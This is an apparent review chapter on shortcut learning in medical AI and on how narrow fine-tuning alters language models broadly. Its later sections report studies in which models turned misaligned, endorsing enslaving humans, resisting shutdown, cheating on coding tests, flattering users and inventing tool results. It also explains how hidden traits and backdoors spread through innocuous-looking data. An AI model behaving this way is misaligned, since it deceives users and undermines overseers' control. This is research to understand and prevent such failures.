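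Even that measurement depends on what counts as a prediction, because the model produces a new score for each patient every 15 minutes. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version, without local fine-tuning, on 31,951 hospitalisations in two ways.

In the usual patient-level method, each patient counts once. For patients who developed sepsis, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else, the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86. In the prediction-level method, they looked at each hour of a stay, took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUROC, averaged over those hours, was 0.62.

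The patient-level method overstates the model's performance because it uses information about what happens later. For patients with sepsis, it counts only the eight hours that matter and discards any earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis also had less time to set off a false alarm, since half of them stayed less than five hours. There were 24 false alerts for every true one when counted by prediction, compared with six when counted by patient. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as some hospitals do, the AUROC fell to 0.53.

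The prediction-level figure depends on the length of the window and on how the analyst combines the hours, so it is not definitive. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions, with a 12-hour window, and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for the locally fine-tuned model. The two results from the Tufts hospitals differ even though they come from one unchanged model and the same patients, so a reported AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

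### What a model encodes and what it uses

Chest X-ray models can recognise a patient's sex and race, and some people take this as evidence that the models' diagnoses depend on those characteristics. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether that follows in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They used 230,697 X-rays from one American hospital, 24 patient characteristics and ten findings such as pneumonia. Their main analysis covered six image models that had not been trained on X-rays from this collection.

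1. A model turned each X-ray into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the image.
2. The researchers trained a simple classifier to detect a finding from these numbers.
3. They used linear regression to estimate the part of the embedding that a characteristic, such as sex, could predict, and subtracted it.
4. They retrained the classifier on what remained and measured how much its AUROC fell.

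Sex was the easiest characteristic to predict from the embeddings, with an AUROC of 0.942, but removing it lowered performance at detecting findings by less than 0.001. Race (Black or White) had an AUROC of 0.83, and removing it lowered performance by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict, with an AUROC of 0.774, but removing it caused the largest drop, 0.018. The size of the drop depended much more on how strongly a characteristic was associated with a finding in the patients' records than on how easy the characteristic was to predict.

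This is a strong argument against inferring a shortcut from the mere presence of information in a model. But it applies to simple classifiers trained on fixed embeddings, not to every deployed system. The subtraction also removed only the information a linear formula could find, and a small neural network could still recover sex from the remaining numbers with an AUROC of 0.97. Kim and colleagues tried a nonlinear removal method on five characteristics and got the same ranking, with sex and race still mattering least.

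A model's largest dependence may be medically relevant rather than a shortcut. Heart failure often causes fluid to collect in and around the lungs, so it may be appropriate for a model to respond to its visible signs. A model that depends little on race can still be more accurate for some racial groups than others. AUROC differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, and removing race together with related heart conditions did not narrow the gap.

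### Searching the data and editing the images

Developers can look for possible shortcuts before they train a model. In July 2026, Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration announced a tool for this called G-AUDIT (ICT&health, *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*, 2026). *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. For every recorded attribute of the data, such as a patient's age or the year of a photograph, the tool calculates two scores. *Utility* measures how much the attribute reveals about the label, and *detectability* measures how well a model can infer the attribute from the image. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut, because a model can detect it and use it to predict the label.

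They applied the tool to 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, labelled as malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size ranked as the greatest risks, above any attribute of the patient. Image size can reveal which camera or clinic produced a photograph, though it has nothing to do with cancer. Traces of the original size remained even after the researchers resized all the images to the same dimensions. They planted an artificial attribute of similar utility and estimated that a model relying on such a cue could lose about 0.2 in AUROC if the cue stopped working.

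This is a worst-case estimate, since G-AUDIT finds shortcuts that a model could use but does not show that any model uses them. It can also examine only recorded attributes, so it would not have found the bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs unless the data included a column for bubbles.

The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* quotes Mathias Unberath, one of the tool's developers, as saying that "we have zero control" over what a model uses to make its predictions. This is too strong, because a developer who learns that image size predicts cancer in a data set can collect data in which it does not. The tool would be of little use if developers couldn't make such corrections. Unberath's example of two clinics is more persuasive. If a cancer clinic photographs lesions next to a ruler and a general clinic does not, a model can learn that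 rulers indicate cancer, then fail on pictures that patients take with their phones.

Other tools do not need a list of attributes. The system in *S²COPE* (2026) proposes descriptions of visual features, and on skin images it proposed "orange circular marker" without being told to look for markers. Clinics had placed coloured patches beside many benign lesions in that dataset. When the researchers inserted a patch into photographs of malignant lesions that a classifier had identified correctly, the classifier got 74.9% of them wrong. Retraining it without the patched training images lowered the figure only to 59.9%.

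Automatic searches can also raise false alarms. Cajas and colleagues built a toolkit of 20 methods for detecting shortcuts and tested 12 of them on artificial data. Three gave a positive result every time, even when the data contained no shortcut. Counting a shortcut only when at least seven methods detected it eliminated the false alarms in this test.

Image editing gives more direct evidence about a trained model. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to add a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray and leave the rest of the anatomy unchanged. Radiologists judged about 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For six of the eight diseases tried, the requested disease appeared in 89% to 99% of the images.

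The researchers then gave edited X-rays to four existing diagnostic models. Adding one disease to an X-ray also changed the models' predictions for the others. A lung mass, for example, raised one model's predictions by 20 to 58 percentile points for every disease tested. The models seem to have learned partly to recognise sick patients in general, which works in training because diseases often occur together.

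Some of these changes may have been correct, because the editing sometimes altered more than intended. For most of the other diseases, radiologists saw an unrequested enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images. Depending on the disease, this could explain part of the models' response.

Cooke and colleagues also trained a model on both real and edited X-rays. Compared with a similar model trained only on real ones, it responded much less to unrelated diseases, and its AUROC was 3% to 19% higher in internal tests. But each edited image had only one added disease, and the model tended to underestimate the chance of a second disease when it detected a first.

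## Narrow fine-tuning that changes language models broadly

A network trained from random weights gets its behaviour from its training examples. A language model, however, has already learned in pretraining to continue almost any kind of text, including careful and careless code, sound and dangerous advice, and the speech of good and bad characters. Fine-tuning it on a few hundred or a few thousand examples mainly changes which of these behaviours it produces.

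*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this as a common view among AI developers and cites evidence on both sides. Language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, which suggests that later training adds little. But small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles appeared to gain a new ability.

If fine-tuning mostly selects among a model's existing behaviours, designers need to know how many behaviours a small dataset selects besides the intended ones. The loss on programming examples does not penalise changes in the model's answers about ethics or history.

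### Insecure code and malicious answers

The best-known example is emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues released their first results in February 2025 and describe the experiment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code containing a security flaw. The requests did not mention security, and the answers contained no comment or warning.

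As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests. The researchers also asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another language model scored the answers for harmfulness, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. These answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology, and recommendations to commit crimes. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

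Three comparisons narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so programming data alone was not responsible. Models trained on the same insecure code did not become misaligned either if the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class, so the effect depended on how an answer related to its request. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply, but they did not show the same broad misalignment, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests. Training on insecure code had therefore done something other than remove the habit of refusing.

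Fine-tuning on other narrow datasets, such as bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports, has also produced misalignment, at rates of up to 40%. Betley and colleagues also used lists of numbers generated by a model that they had instructed to be evil, leaving the instruction out of the training data. The lists often included numbers such as 666 and 911. Fine-tuning on them produced the most misalignment when the test questions had the same format as the training prompts. Asking the insecure-code models to write their answers as Python strings also made misaligned answers more common, even in some models that had seemed unaffected. Tests that use only an ordinary question format can therefore miss much of the change.

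### Old bird names

Harmless examples can also have broad effects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three passes through just 208 examples. Every prompt asked for the name of a bird species, and every answer was a name used in the 19th century but not today.

The model then behaved in other contexts as if it were the 19th century. It gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. A second model, trained to use the German names of cities that are now in Poland or Czechia, behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. Another, trained to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish, gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Some of the experiments also worked on open models, so the behaviour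 is not specific to GPT-4.1.

Betley and colleagues explain the bird result in terms of probability. Suppose a modern speaker would give an outdated bird name one time in ten, and a 19th-century speaker would always give one. If the answers are independent, 208 outdated names in a row are 10²⁰⁸ times as probable from the 19th-century speaker as from the modern one. That ratio would outweigh almost any initial preference for a modern speaker.

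But someone who is modern in every respect except the naming of birds would give the same 208 answers with the same probability. The examples therefore fit both this speaker and the 19th-century one equally well, just as the images of stars and moons fit both shape and position. The model's inductive bias must determine which speaker it learns to imitate.

The researchers suggest that the bias comes from pretraining, because the training text includes work by many 19th-century writers but none by people who sound Victorian only when asked about birds. They also cite an experiment with bad medical advice, in which a model misaligned only about medicine needed larger weight changes than a broadly misaligned one to fit the training data equally well. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results. They say they have no general theory that predicts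 which datasets will have such effects, and that one may be hard to find.

### Traits passed on through numbers

A person who read the bird names might notice that they were old, but in *subliminal learning* the training data have no visible connection to the behaviour they produce. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

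1. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls. This was the teacher.
2. They had the teacher continue lists of numbers 30,000 times, discarded any output that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers, and kept 10,000 of the rest.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on these lists, without the instruction about owls.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

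The student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Numbers from a teacher with no instruction, or from teachers told to prefer something else, did not have this effect.

Misalignment spread in the same way. The teacher was a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and the researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations from its lists. The student gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of aligned teachers. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems. The researchers kept only solutions that had the right answer and that another model judged harmless, discarding 56%. About 8% of the student's answers to unrelated questions were still misaligned.

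Several findings make it unlikely that the preference came from a hidden reference to owls that escaped the filters. Putting the same lists in a model's prompt, without training on them, did not change its favourite animal. Students also picked up the preference reliably only when they and their teacher had started from the same weights. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, but they share a starting point, according to an OpenAI developer. If the numbers had a meaning related to owls, other models should have been able to learn it too. By contrast, the altered photographs in Ilyas and colleagues' adversarial-example experiments contain patterns that unrelated networks can use.

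A short calculation shows why the shared starting point matters. Suppose a teacher and a student begin with identical weights, and the teacher takes one small training step, Δ = −ε∇*L*, to lower some loss *L*. On any input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* states how much each output changes with each weight. If the student then takes a step to reduce its squared difference from the teacher, its weights change by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The dot product of the two changes is

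Δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = η|*J*Δ|²,

which is never negative. The student's step therefore also lowers *L*, except in the special case where the product is zero. The input can be anything, including a list of numbers, because the argument does not depend on its meaning.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this result and confirmed the effect in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. They gave the teacher extra outputs unrelated to digits and trained a student to match only those outputs on random images. The student became good at recognising digits, although its training included no pictures of digits or their labels. This worked only if the student started with the same weights as the teacher or had first learned to behave like the teacher's starting network.

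The theorem applies to a single small step and gives only the direction of the change, so it does not show whether the effect will be large enough to notice after thousands of steps.

### Is subliminal learning a product of low-rank fine-tuning?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect in language models comes from a particular way of fine-tuning them. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the original weight matrix *W*₀ stays fixed and training adds a correction made from two thin matrices:

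*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*.

*B* has *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows, where *r* is called the rank, and α sets the size of the correction. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 16 million entries, but with a rank of 8 the two thin matrices have only 64,000 in total. Training therefore takes far fewer computing resources, but the kinds of change it can make are also more limited.

Nief and colleagues repeated the number experiment on open models and varied the rank. When the teacher had a preference for wolves, a student based on Qwen2.5-7B named the wolf 1.0% of the time at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning. The preference for cats was strongest at rank 8 and for eagles at rank 64, while there was no effect for dolphins. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights.

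The effect also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question. The students had trained with Qwen's default prompt, which begins by identifying the model as Qwen. When the test left out that prompt, the wolf student's figure fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. Much of the effect came from how the model processed the word "Qwen". Switching on the low-rank correction only at that word recovered most of the preference for cats and eagles.

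These results are good evidence that subliminal learning is fragile in small open language models and that its strength depends on technical settings. They do not show that it arises only from low-rank fine-tuning. The theorem does not assume a low rank, and the digit experiment used a small ordinary network with no low-rank correction. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the larger and more regular effects in GPT models have the same cause. With higher ranks, the study also found the effect for more animals in open models than Cloud and colleagues had.

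LoRA is also widely used, so an effect that occurred only with it would still matter to many developers. They have the most reason for concern when they train a model on the outputs of an earlier version of itself, because the two are likely to share a starting point.

### Accidental patterns in ordinary training data

Few developers train models on insecure code or on lists of numbers generated by a teacher model that prefers owls, but nearly all assemble post-training data (the examples that turn a pretrained model into an assistant) from many separate collections. One collection may teach programming, another mathematics and a third when to refuse. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that models also learn accidental differences between these collections. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct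 answer was 5+8=13.

They traced several such failures in Tülu 3, an assistant that the research institute Ai2 built on Llama 3.1. Ai2 has published Tülu 3's training data.

| Pattern in the training data | Behaviour of the trained model |
|---|---|
| The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, 85% of them in one programming collection | Writes code in reply to formally worded questions about language |
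| 220 of 940,000 prompts teach the model that Ai2 made it | Sometimes says that Ai2 also made other companies' models |
| In one mathematics collection, 23% of prompts use LaTeX, a typesetting code, and 65% of answers use a software tool | Uses the tool 50% more often when a question contains LaTeX, and invents its results because it has no access to it |
| Data-extraction tasks have a fixed layout and very short answers | Gives answers 70% shorter to logic questions in that layout, with a 14% drop in accuracy |
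| About 250 answers reject false claims about inventors | Denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod |

These are shortcuts similar to those image classifiers learn, but in post-training the designer may never have specified when a behavior should apply. For instance, the examples show the model contradicting false claims about inventors but include too few true claims in the same form to show when it should agree.

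Murray and colleagues tested the cause of the lightning-rod case by retraining the model. It denied true claims less often when the data contained fewer rejections of false claims, or when they added examples that accepted true ones. Every version still rejected more than 90% of false claims. Removing the larger collection that taught the model to push back against users also made it less likely to contradict true statements, so the separate collections had acted together. This is direct evidence that designers can correct such a failure once they have found its source.

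Finding the source is much harder for commercial models, because their training data are secret. The researchers used an automated search that combines features of prompts, scores the replies and focuses on the combinations that produce the worst ones. Of the 75 prompts from each search for unjustified contradictions, 52% produced one from Claude Haiku 4.5, 23% from GPT-5.1 and 9% from Claude Opus 4.5. These figures measure how easily a targeted search finds failures, not how often users encounter them. Still, many failures recurred when the prompt was reworded, so they did not depend on its exact wording.

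Supervised data is also an incomplete explanation for Tülu 3's habit of inventing tool results, because the model went through reinforcement learning afterwards, including training on mathematics with checked answers. The habit survived that stage. Early evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can either weaken or strengthen such habits.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, looked for more datasets that seem ordinary but change a model's behaviour elsewhere. Their automated search produced 6,575, compared with only dozens from earlier work. Most contain about 150 prompts and answers, and together they cover eight unwanted behaviours, such as recommending self-harm and resisting shutdown. The search used a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, but many of the datasets had the same effect on larger models and models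 from other developers.

They also cite an unintended case. Anthropic found only after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that a collection of business-skills data used to train the model had made it more dishonest. The company used the finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

### Explaining the spread by personas

According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, a language model learns during pretraining to imitate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, training on a prompt and answer should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt.

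This explains several of the strangest results. A programmer who slips security flaws into a customer's code without saying so is probably malicious or careless, whereas one who writes flawed code for a class is following instructions. As this explanation would lead us to expect, the model became misaligned in the first case and not in the second. Developers now use the same idea in a remedy called inoculation prompting. Similarly, someone who uses Victorian names for birds probably lives in Victorian times, so a model trained to use those names should respond as if it does too.

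Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that became stronger after training on insecure code. Misaligned answers became more common when they artificially strengthened the pattern and less common when they weakened it. The pattern is also active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in its pretraining text. This is what one would expect if fine-tuning had brought out an existing character instead of building a new one.

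The account explains other results less well. It is hard to say what sort of character would write one list of three-digit numbers and not another, or why a preference for owls passes only between models with the same starting weights. Answering a formally worded question with computer code does not suggest any recognisable personality either, and simple correlations between cues and responses explain that failure better.

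Marks and colleagues discuss a further difficulty for the persona theory. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered no, and then corrected itself, which real people and fictional characters rarely do. The researchers' best guess is that the model was trying to imitate a consistent Assistant and failed because its training had taught it contradictory things about how the Assistant answers. That may be right, but few observations could count against the theory if human-like behaviour is taken as evidence for it and strange behaviour as failed imitation. The researchers say they are unsure how complete the theory is.

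In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that a default persona influences a model's behaviour under every system prompt, and that other prompts add local personas on top. From this they derive a more testable prediction, that a habit learned under a prompt whose persona is close to the default should spread widely, while one learned under a more distant persona should appear only under that prompt.

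To test this, they trained two open models on four habits, including flattery and mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts, with a separate fine-tuned model for each combination, 120 in all. The goblin habit came from a real incident in which OpenAI had rewarded a "nerdy" persona for metaphors about creatures, and its chatbot began to mention goblins in unsuitable conversations.

Before training, they measured the distance between the model's average internal activity under each prompt and under the default. Afterwards, they compared how often the habit appeared under the training prompt and under others. The greater the distance, the less the habit tended to spread to other prompts (the average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B). They also changed the distance deliberately, by using ordinary web text to train a model with a "playful mentor" prompt to answer as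 it would by default. When they then taught it to cheat on programming tests, the cheating spread fully to other prompts. Without the extra training, it had been 18.5 percentage points less common under other prompts than under the training prompt.

This is better evidence than a correlation alone, but it covers only fixed system prompts. Zhao and colleagues say that distance can rank training prompts by how far a habit will spread, but cannot predict how much it will spread. The theory also does not predict which other traits will change with the trained one.

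In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) strengthened 24 traits one at a time in three models and measured the effect on the other traits. If strengthening a trait simply selected a persona, the side effects should be similar whichever method the researchers used. The side effects of supervised fine-tuning in one model had a rank correlation of 0.71 with those of supervised fine-tuning in other models, but only 0.42 with those of reinforcement learning in the same model. Hunter and colleagues conclude that this challenges the strong form of the persona selection model.

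The way personality traits go together in people also only weakly predicted the side effects of supervised fine-tuning, with a correlation of about 0.32. Training for cooperation, for example, made models less agreeable and more willing to comply with harmful requests.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) proposes a different explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training and lets the pretrained model's behaviour return. Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The pretrained version and the one fine-tuned on insecure code assigned similarly high probabilities to a harmful reply, while the safety-trained version assigned it a much lower probability. He also found that training on identical insecure code moved the weights in different, sometimes opposite, directions depending on whether the user had asked for it.

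Hunter and colleagues found some support for this idea, since one of their models drifted towards its pretrained version whichever trait they trained. But erosion cannot be the whole explanation. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model that had no safety training, and it gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code but not after training on secure code. This comparison is somewhat uncertain because the model answered only in code, and a line of code can be both insecure and malicious. The bird-name result is a clearer counterexample, because a pretrained model does not normally assume that it is the 19th century.

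### Artificial data and uneven effects

Language models wrote at least part of the data in most of these experiments, and usually every example had the same flaw. Real training sets are more mixed. In one study that Betley and colleagues cite, emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples contained insecure code. In the same study, training on incorrect answers written by people also caused broad misalignment, but the affected models tended to become incoherent as well.

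Even the GPT-4o model that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code gave acceptable answers about 80% of the time to the questions they selected, and they acknowledge that these questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. Ye and colleagues kept a dataset if it raised the unwanted behaviour clearly above its usual rate and at least three test answers showed it, so some of the 6,575 datasets may have small effects. They searched for such datasets deliberately, so the total does not indicate how common these datasets are among the ones developers use.

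Results also differ between models for reasons that nobody fully understands. Emergent misalignment was generally more common in larger models, except within Google's Gemma family. Nief and colleagues found subliminal learning in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1. Wen and colleagues found that the effect of the insecure code varied even between checkpoints of the same model.

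## Tests of whether the outcome can be forecast from the data

Someone who understands a training method should be able to say, before any training, what a dataset will teach a model. Researchers mostly fitted the persona explanations of emergent misalignment to results they already had, so those explanations do not show this kind of understanding. Several studies from 2026 test for it directly. A forecaster (a person, a language model or a formula) predicts the effects of fine-tuning without seeing the results, and the researchers compare the forecast with what happened.

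People have not been good at forecasting a dataset's side effects so far. Ye and colleagues gave machine-learning researchers 64 datasets whose side effects ranged from fairly obvious to very surprising. In 63% of trials, the researchers correctly identified a behaviour that the dataset caused, where guessing would have been right in 50%. A leading language model was right in 86% on the same datasets, so the data contained many signs of the side effects that the researchers missed.

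### Five thousand questions about misalignment

The largest test, *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), has more than 5,000 questions, built from 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception, flattery and resisting shutdown. Ten of the datasets each show one failure in one subject, for example business advice that flatters the customer. Six contain ordinary, correct answers. The other 16 are samples of real training data, most with bad examples mixed in at rates of 10% to 50%.

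Each forecasting question is whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure more common. To find the true answer, the researchers gave the model 200 multiple-choice questions about that failure, 20 times each, before and after fine-tuning. Each had exactly one misaligned option. The answer counted as yes only if the rise in misaligned choices was statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model.

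The researchers reserved the five most capable models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and nine datasets for the final test. A method could learn only from the 12 weaker models and other datasets. This imitates the position of a developer who has results from older models and wants to predict the results for a new one.

Only 95 of the 426 test questions (22%) had the answer yes. A forecaster that always answered no would be right 78% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure here. Chen and colleagues instead report the AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5 however rare the yes answers are. They also report accuracy on a test set resampled so that half the answers are yes.

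Seventeen leading language models made forecasts. Each received 100 training examples, a description of the model to be trained, a definition of the failure with sample questions, and the rule for counting a yes. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. On the balanced test, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, which is about chance. Models asked to forecast the effects of their own training scored 0.448, slightly worse than chance.

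A method that combined four signals reached 0.80, with 69.7% accuracy on the balanced test. The signals are:

1. **The failure's record.** This is how often the failure appeared in past fine-tuning runs on the weaker models.
2. **Coherence.** One language model samples 100 to 200 of the training examples and writes a short report on any bad patterns. A second model reads the report and scores how consistently and deliberately the data push towards the failure in question.
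3. **Breadth.** This is the dataset's highest coherence score for any of the 16 failures. Data that strongly teach one kind of misbehaviour often bring out others.
4. **The starting rate.** This is how often the model chose the misaligned options before training.

A logistic regression fitted to the past runs turns the four numbers into a probability. The table shows how much the forecast depends on looking at the dataset. The last column compares only cases involving the same failure, which is the comparison a developer needs when choosing between datasets.

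| Signals used | Looks at the dataset | AUROC, all questions | AUROC within one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure's record | no | 0.713 | 0.500 |
| Failure's record and starting rate | no | 0.736 | 0.700 |
| All four | yes | 0.797 | 0.792 |

The forecast in the first row uses no information about the dataset, so it cannot distinguish a dangerous dataset from a safe one. It still beats every language model that the researchers asked directly, but only because some failures are much more common than others. Much of the improvement in the second row is an artefact, because a model that starts with a low failure rate has more room for a measurable rise. The rest comes from reading the data.

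For a fixed dataset, though, reading it did not improve the ranking of cases, and only the starting rate differs between models. Chen and colleagues conclude that their method mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is, with a weak correction for the particular model. The headline AUROC also depends on which models and datasets are held out, ranging from 0.71 to 0.90 over 200 random choices.

### How one trait spills over onto others

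Hunter and colleagues asked for finer forecasts. In their study of 24 traits, forecasters had to predict how strongly training for one trait would change each of the others. Each fine-tuning run used 50 example answers, and another language model scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 100 on every trait. The spillover from trait *A* to trait *B* is

*S*(*A* → *B*) = (*m*after − *m*before) / σ,

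where *m* is the average of ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) over the test questions for *B*, *q* is the score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and σ is the typical spread for that trait. The logarithm stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 2 to 6 counts about as much as one from 20 to 40.

Each forecast's score was its rank correlation with the measured spillovers, which is 1 if the forecast puts them in exactly the right order and about 0 if its order is no better than random.

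| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training the same model for other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with the best instructions tried | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data chosen to teach no particular trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
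| The model's forecast of its own changes | 0.24 |

Claude Opus 5.5 could read how the researchers had defined and tested each trait, but saw no results. The prediction in the third row ignores which trait the model was trained for and assumes that fine-tuning always shifts a given model in the same way. It did as well as the system prompt and much better than Claude. Of the results in the table, this is the hardest to reconcile with explaining spillover by the content of the training data. If different models drift in similar directions, such a shift may also account for some of the 0.71 in the first row.

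Reasonable expectations were sometimes wrong about the direction of an effect. Training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 on the spillover scale, whereas the forecast based on human psychology was that compliance would fall. Across all the effects of cooperation training, that forecast had a correlation of −0.44 with the results. Training models to claim that they are sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10, the largest harmful side effect of any seemingly harmless trait.

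### A line from one subject to another

A more regular pattern appears when the trained model's behaviour in one subject is already known. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give either unsafe or flattering answers in a single subject, such as medicine. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings, then measured how often each model behaved the same way in other subjects. For each pair of subjects, the results lay close to a line,

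Φ⁻¹(*p*other) = *a* + *b*Φ⁻¹(*p*trained),

where *p* is the share of bad answers and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which stretches rates near 0% and 100%. Suppose *a* is −0.5 and *b* is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions should then give them to about 31% of questions on home repairs, and one that gives them to 90% should reach about 61%.

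Roughly the same line fitted different models. To test this, the researchers fitted a line to four models and used it to predict the results for the fifth. They measured accuracy by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the fifth model's own average. The median *R*² was 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe advice, with typical errors of about 10 percentage points for both. But in 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, *R*² was negative, meaning that the line predicted worse than that average.

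This is useful to a developer who has tested a model in one subject and wants an estimate for another. But someone has to train the model and measure its bad answers before the line can predict anything, so it is not a forecast from the data. The wide range of settings also helps the fit. Learning rates differed by a factor of up to a million, so some models hardly changed while others gave bad answers almost every time, and a line can easily separate such extremes. The line would be much less informative for models that behave alike in the trained subject, as the 100 copies of BERT did on their standard test.

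The line also depends on how the model is trained. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the line, but updating only the last three layers made the line flatter for unsafe advice. The rates depend on how the answers are judged. Of the same 547,156 answers, 25.4% were judged unsafe under one set of instructions and 4.3% under another, although both sets gave approximately straight lines.

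### Forecasts from inside the model

Some researchers try to forecast the outcome from the model's internal activity before training. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They trained four open models, each on one value at a time, and measured the effect on the other values in situations where two values conflict. Their score is the share of the gap to 100% that training closes. If a model follows a value 60% of the time before training and 80% after, the score is 0.5.

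They then tried to predict these scores from how similar the values were to each other. Similarity between written descriptions of the values had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the scores. They got better forecasts by recording how the model's internal activity differed when it processed answers that supported a value and answers that opposed it. Similarity between these differences reached a rank correlation of 0.45. A forecast based on similarity could reach at most about 0.89, because similarity between two values is the same in both directions and the effects of training are not.

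Two values that sound unrelated may therefore be closely linked in a model, and a developer can detect some of these links before training. But 0.45 is about half the maximum possible, and the method compares values in general, so it would miss an accidental pattern in a particular dataset.

*From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a forecasting method that summarises the internal activity that the training examples produce in a model, then adds this summary to the model's activity while it answers test questions. In one test involving pandas, the method forecast that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters would show a hidden behaviour 23.2% of the time. The actual rate after fine-tuning was 63.4%, so the forecast had the right direction but was far too low. Searches of the data for suspicious words or meanings predicted no risk.

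### Reading the data or consulting past runs

Much of the evidence suggests that forecasts are poor when made from reading the data and fair when made from similar past runs. When Chen and colleagues gave three leading language models a table showing how weaker models had changed after training on the same dataset, their AUROCs rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Most of the gain came from the first past result in the table. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports that results from a single fine-tuning run are enough to train a classifier that predicts which passages a model will memorise word for word, including in other subjects and other model families.

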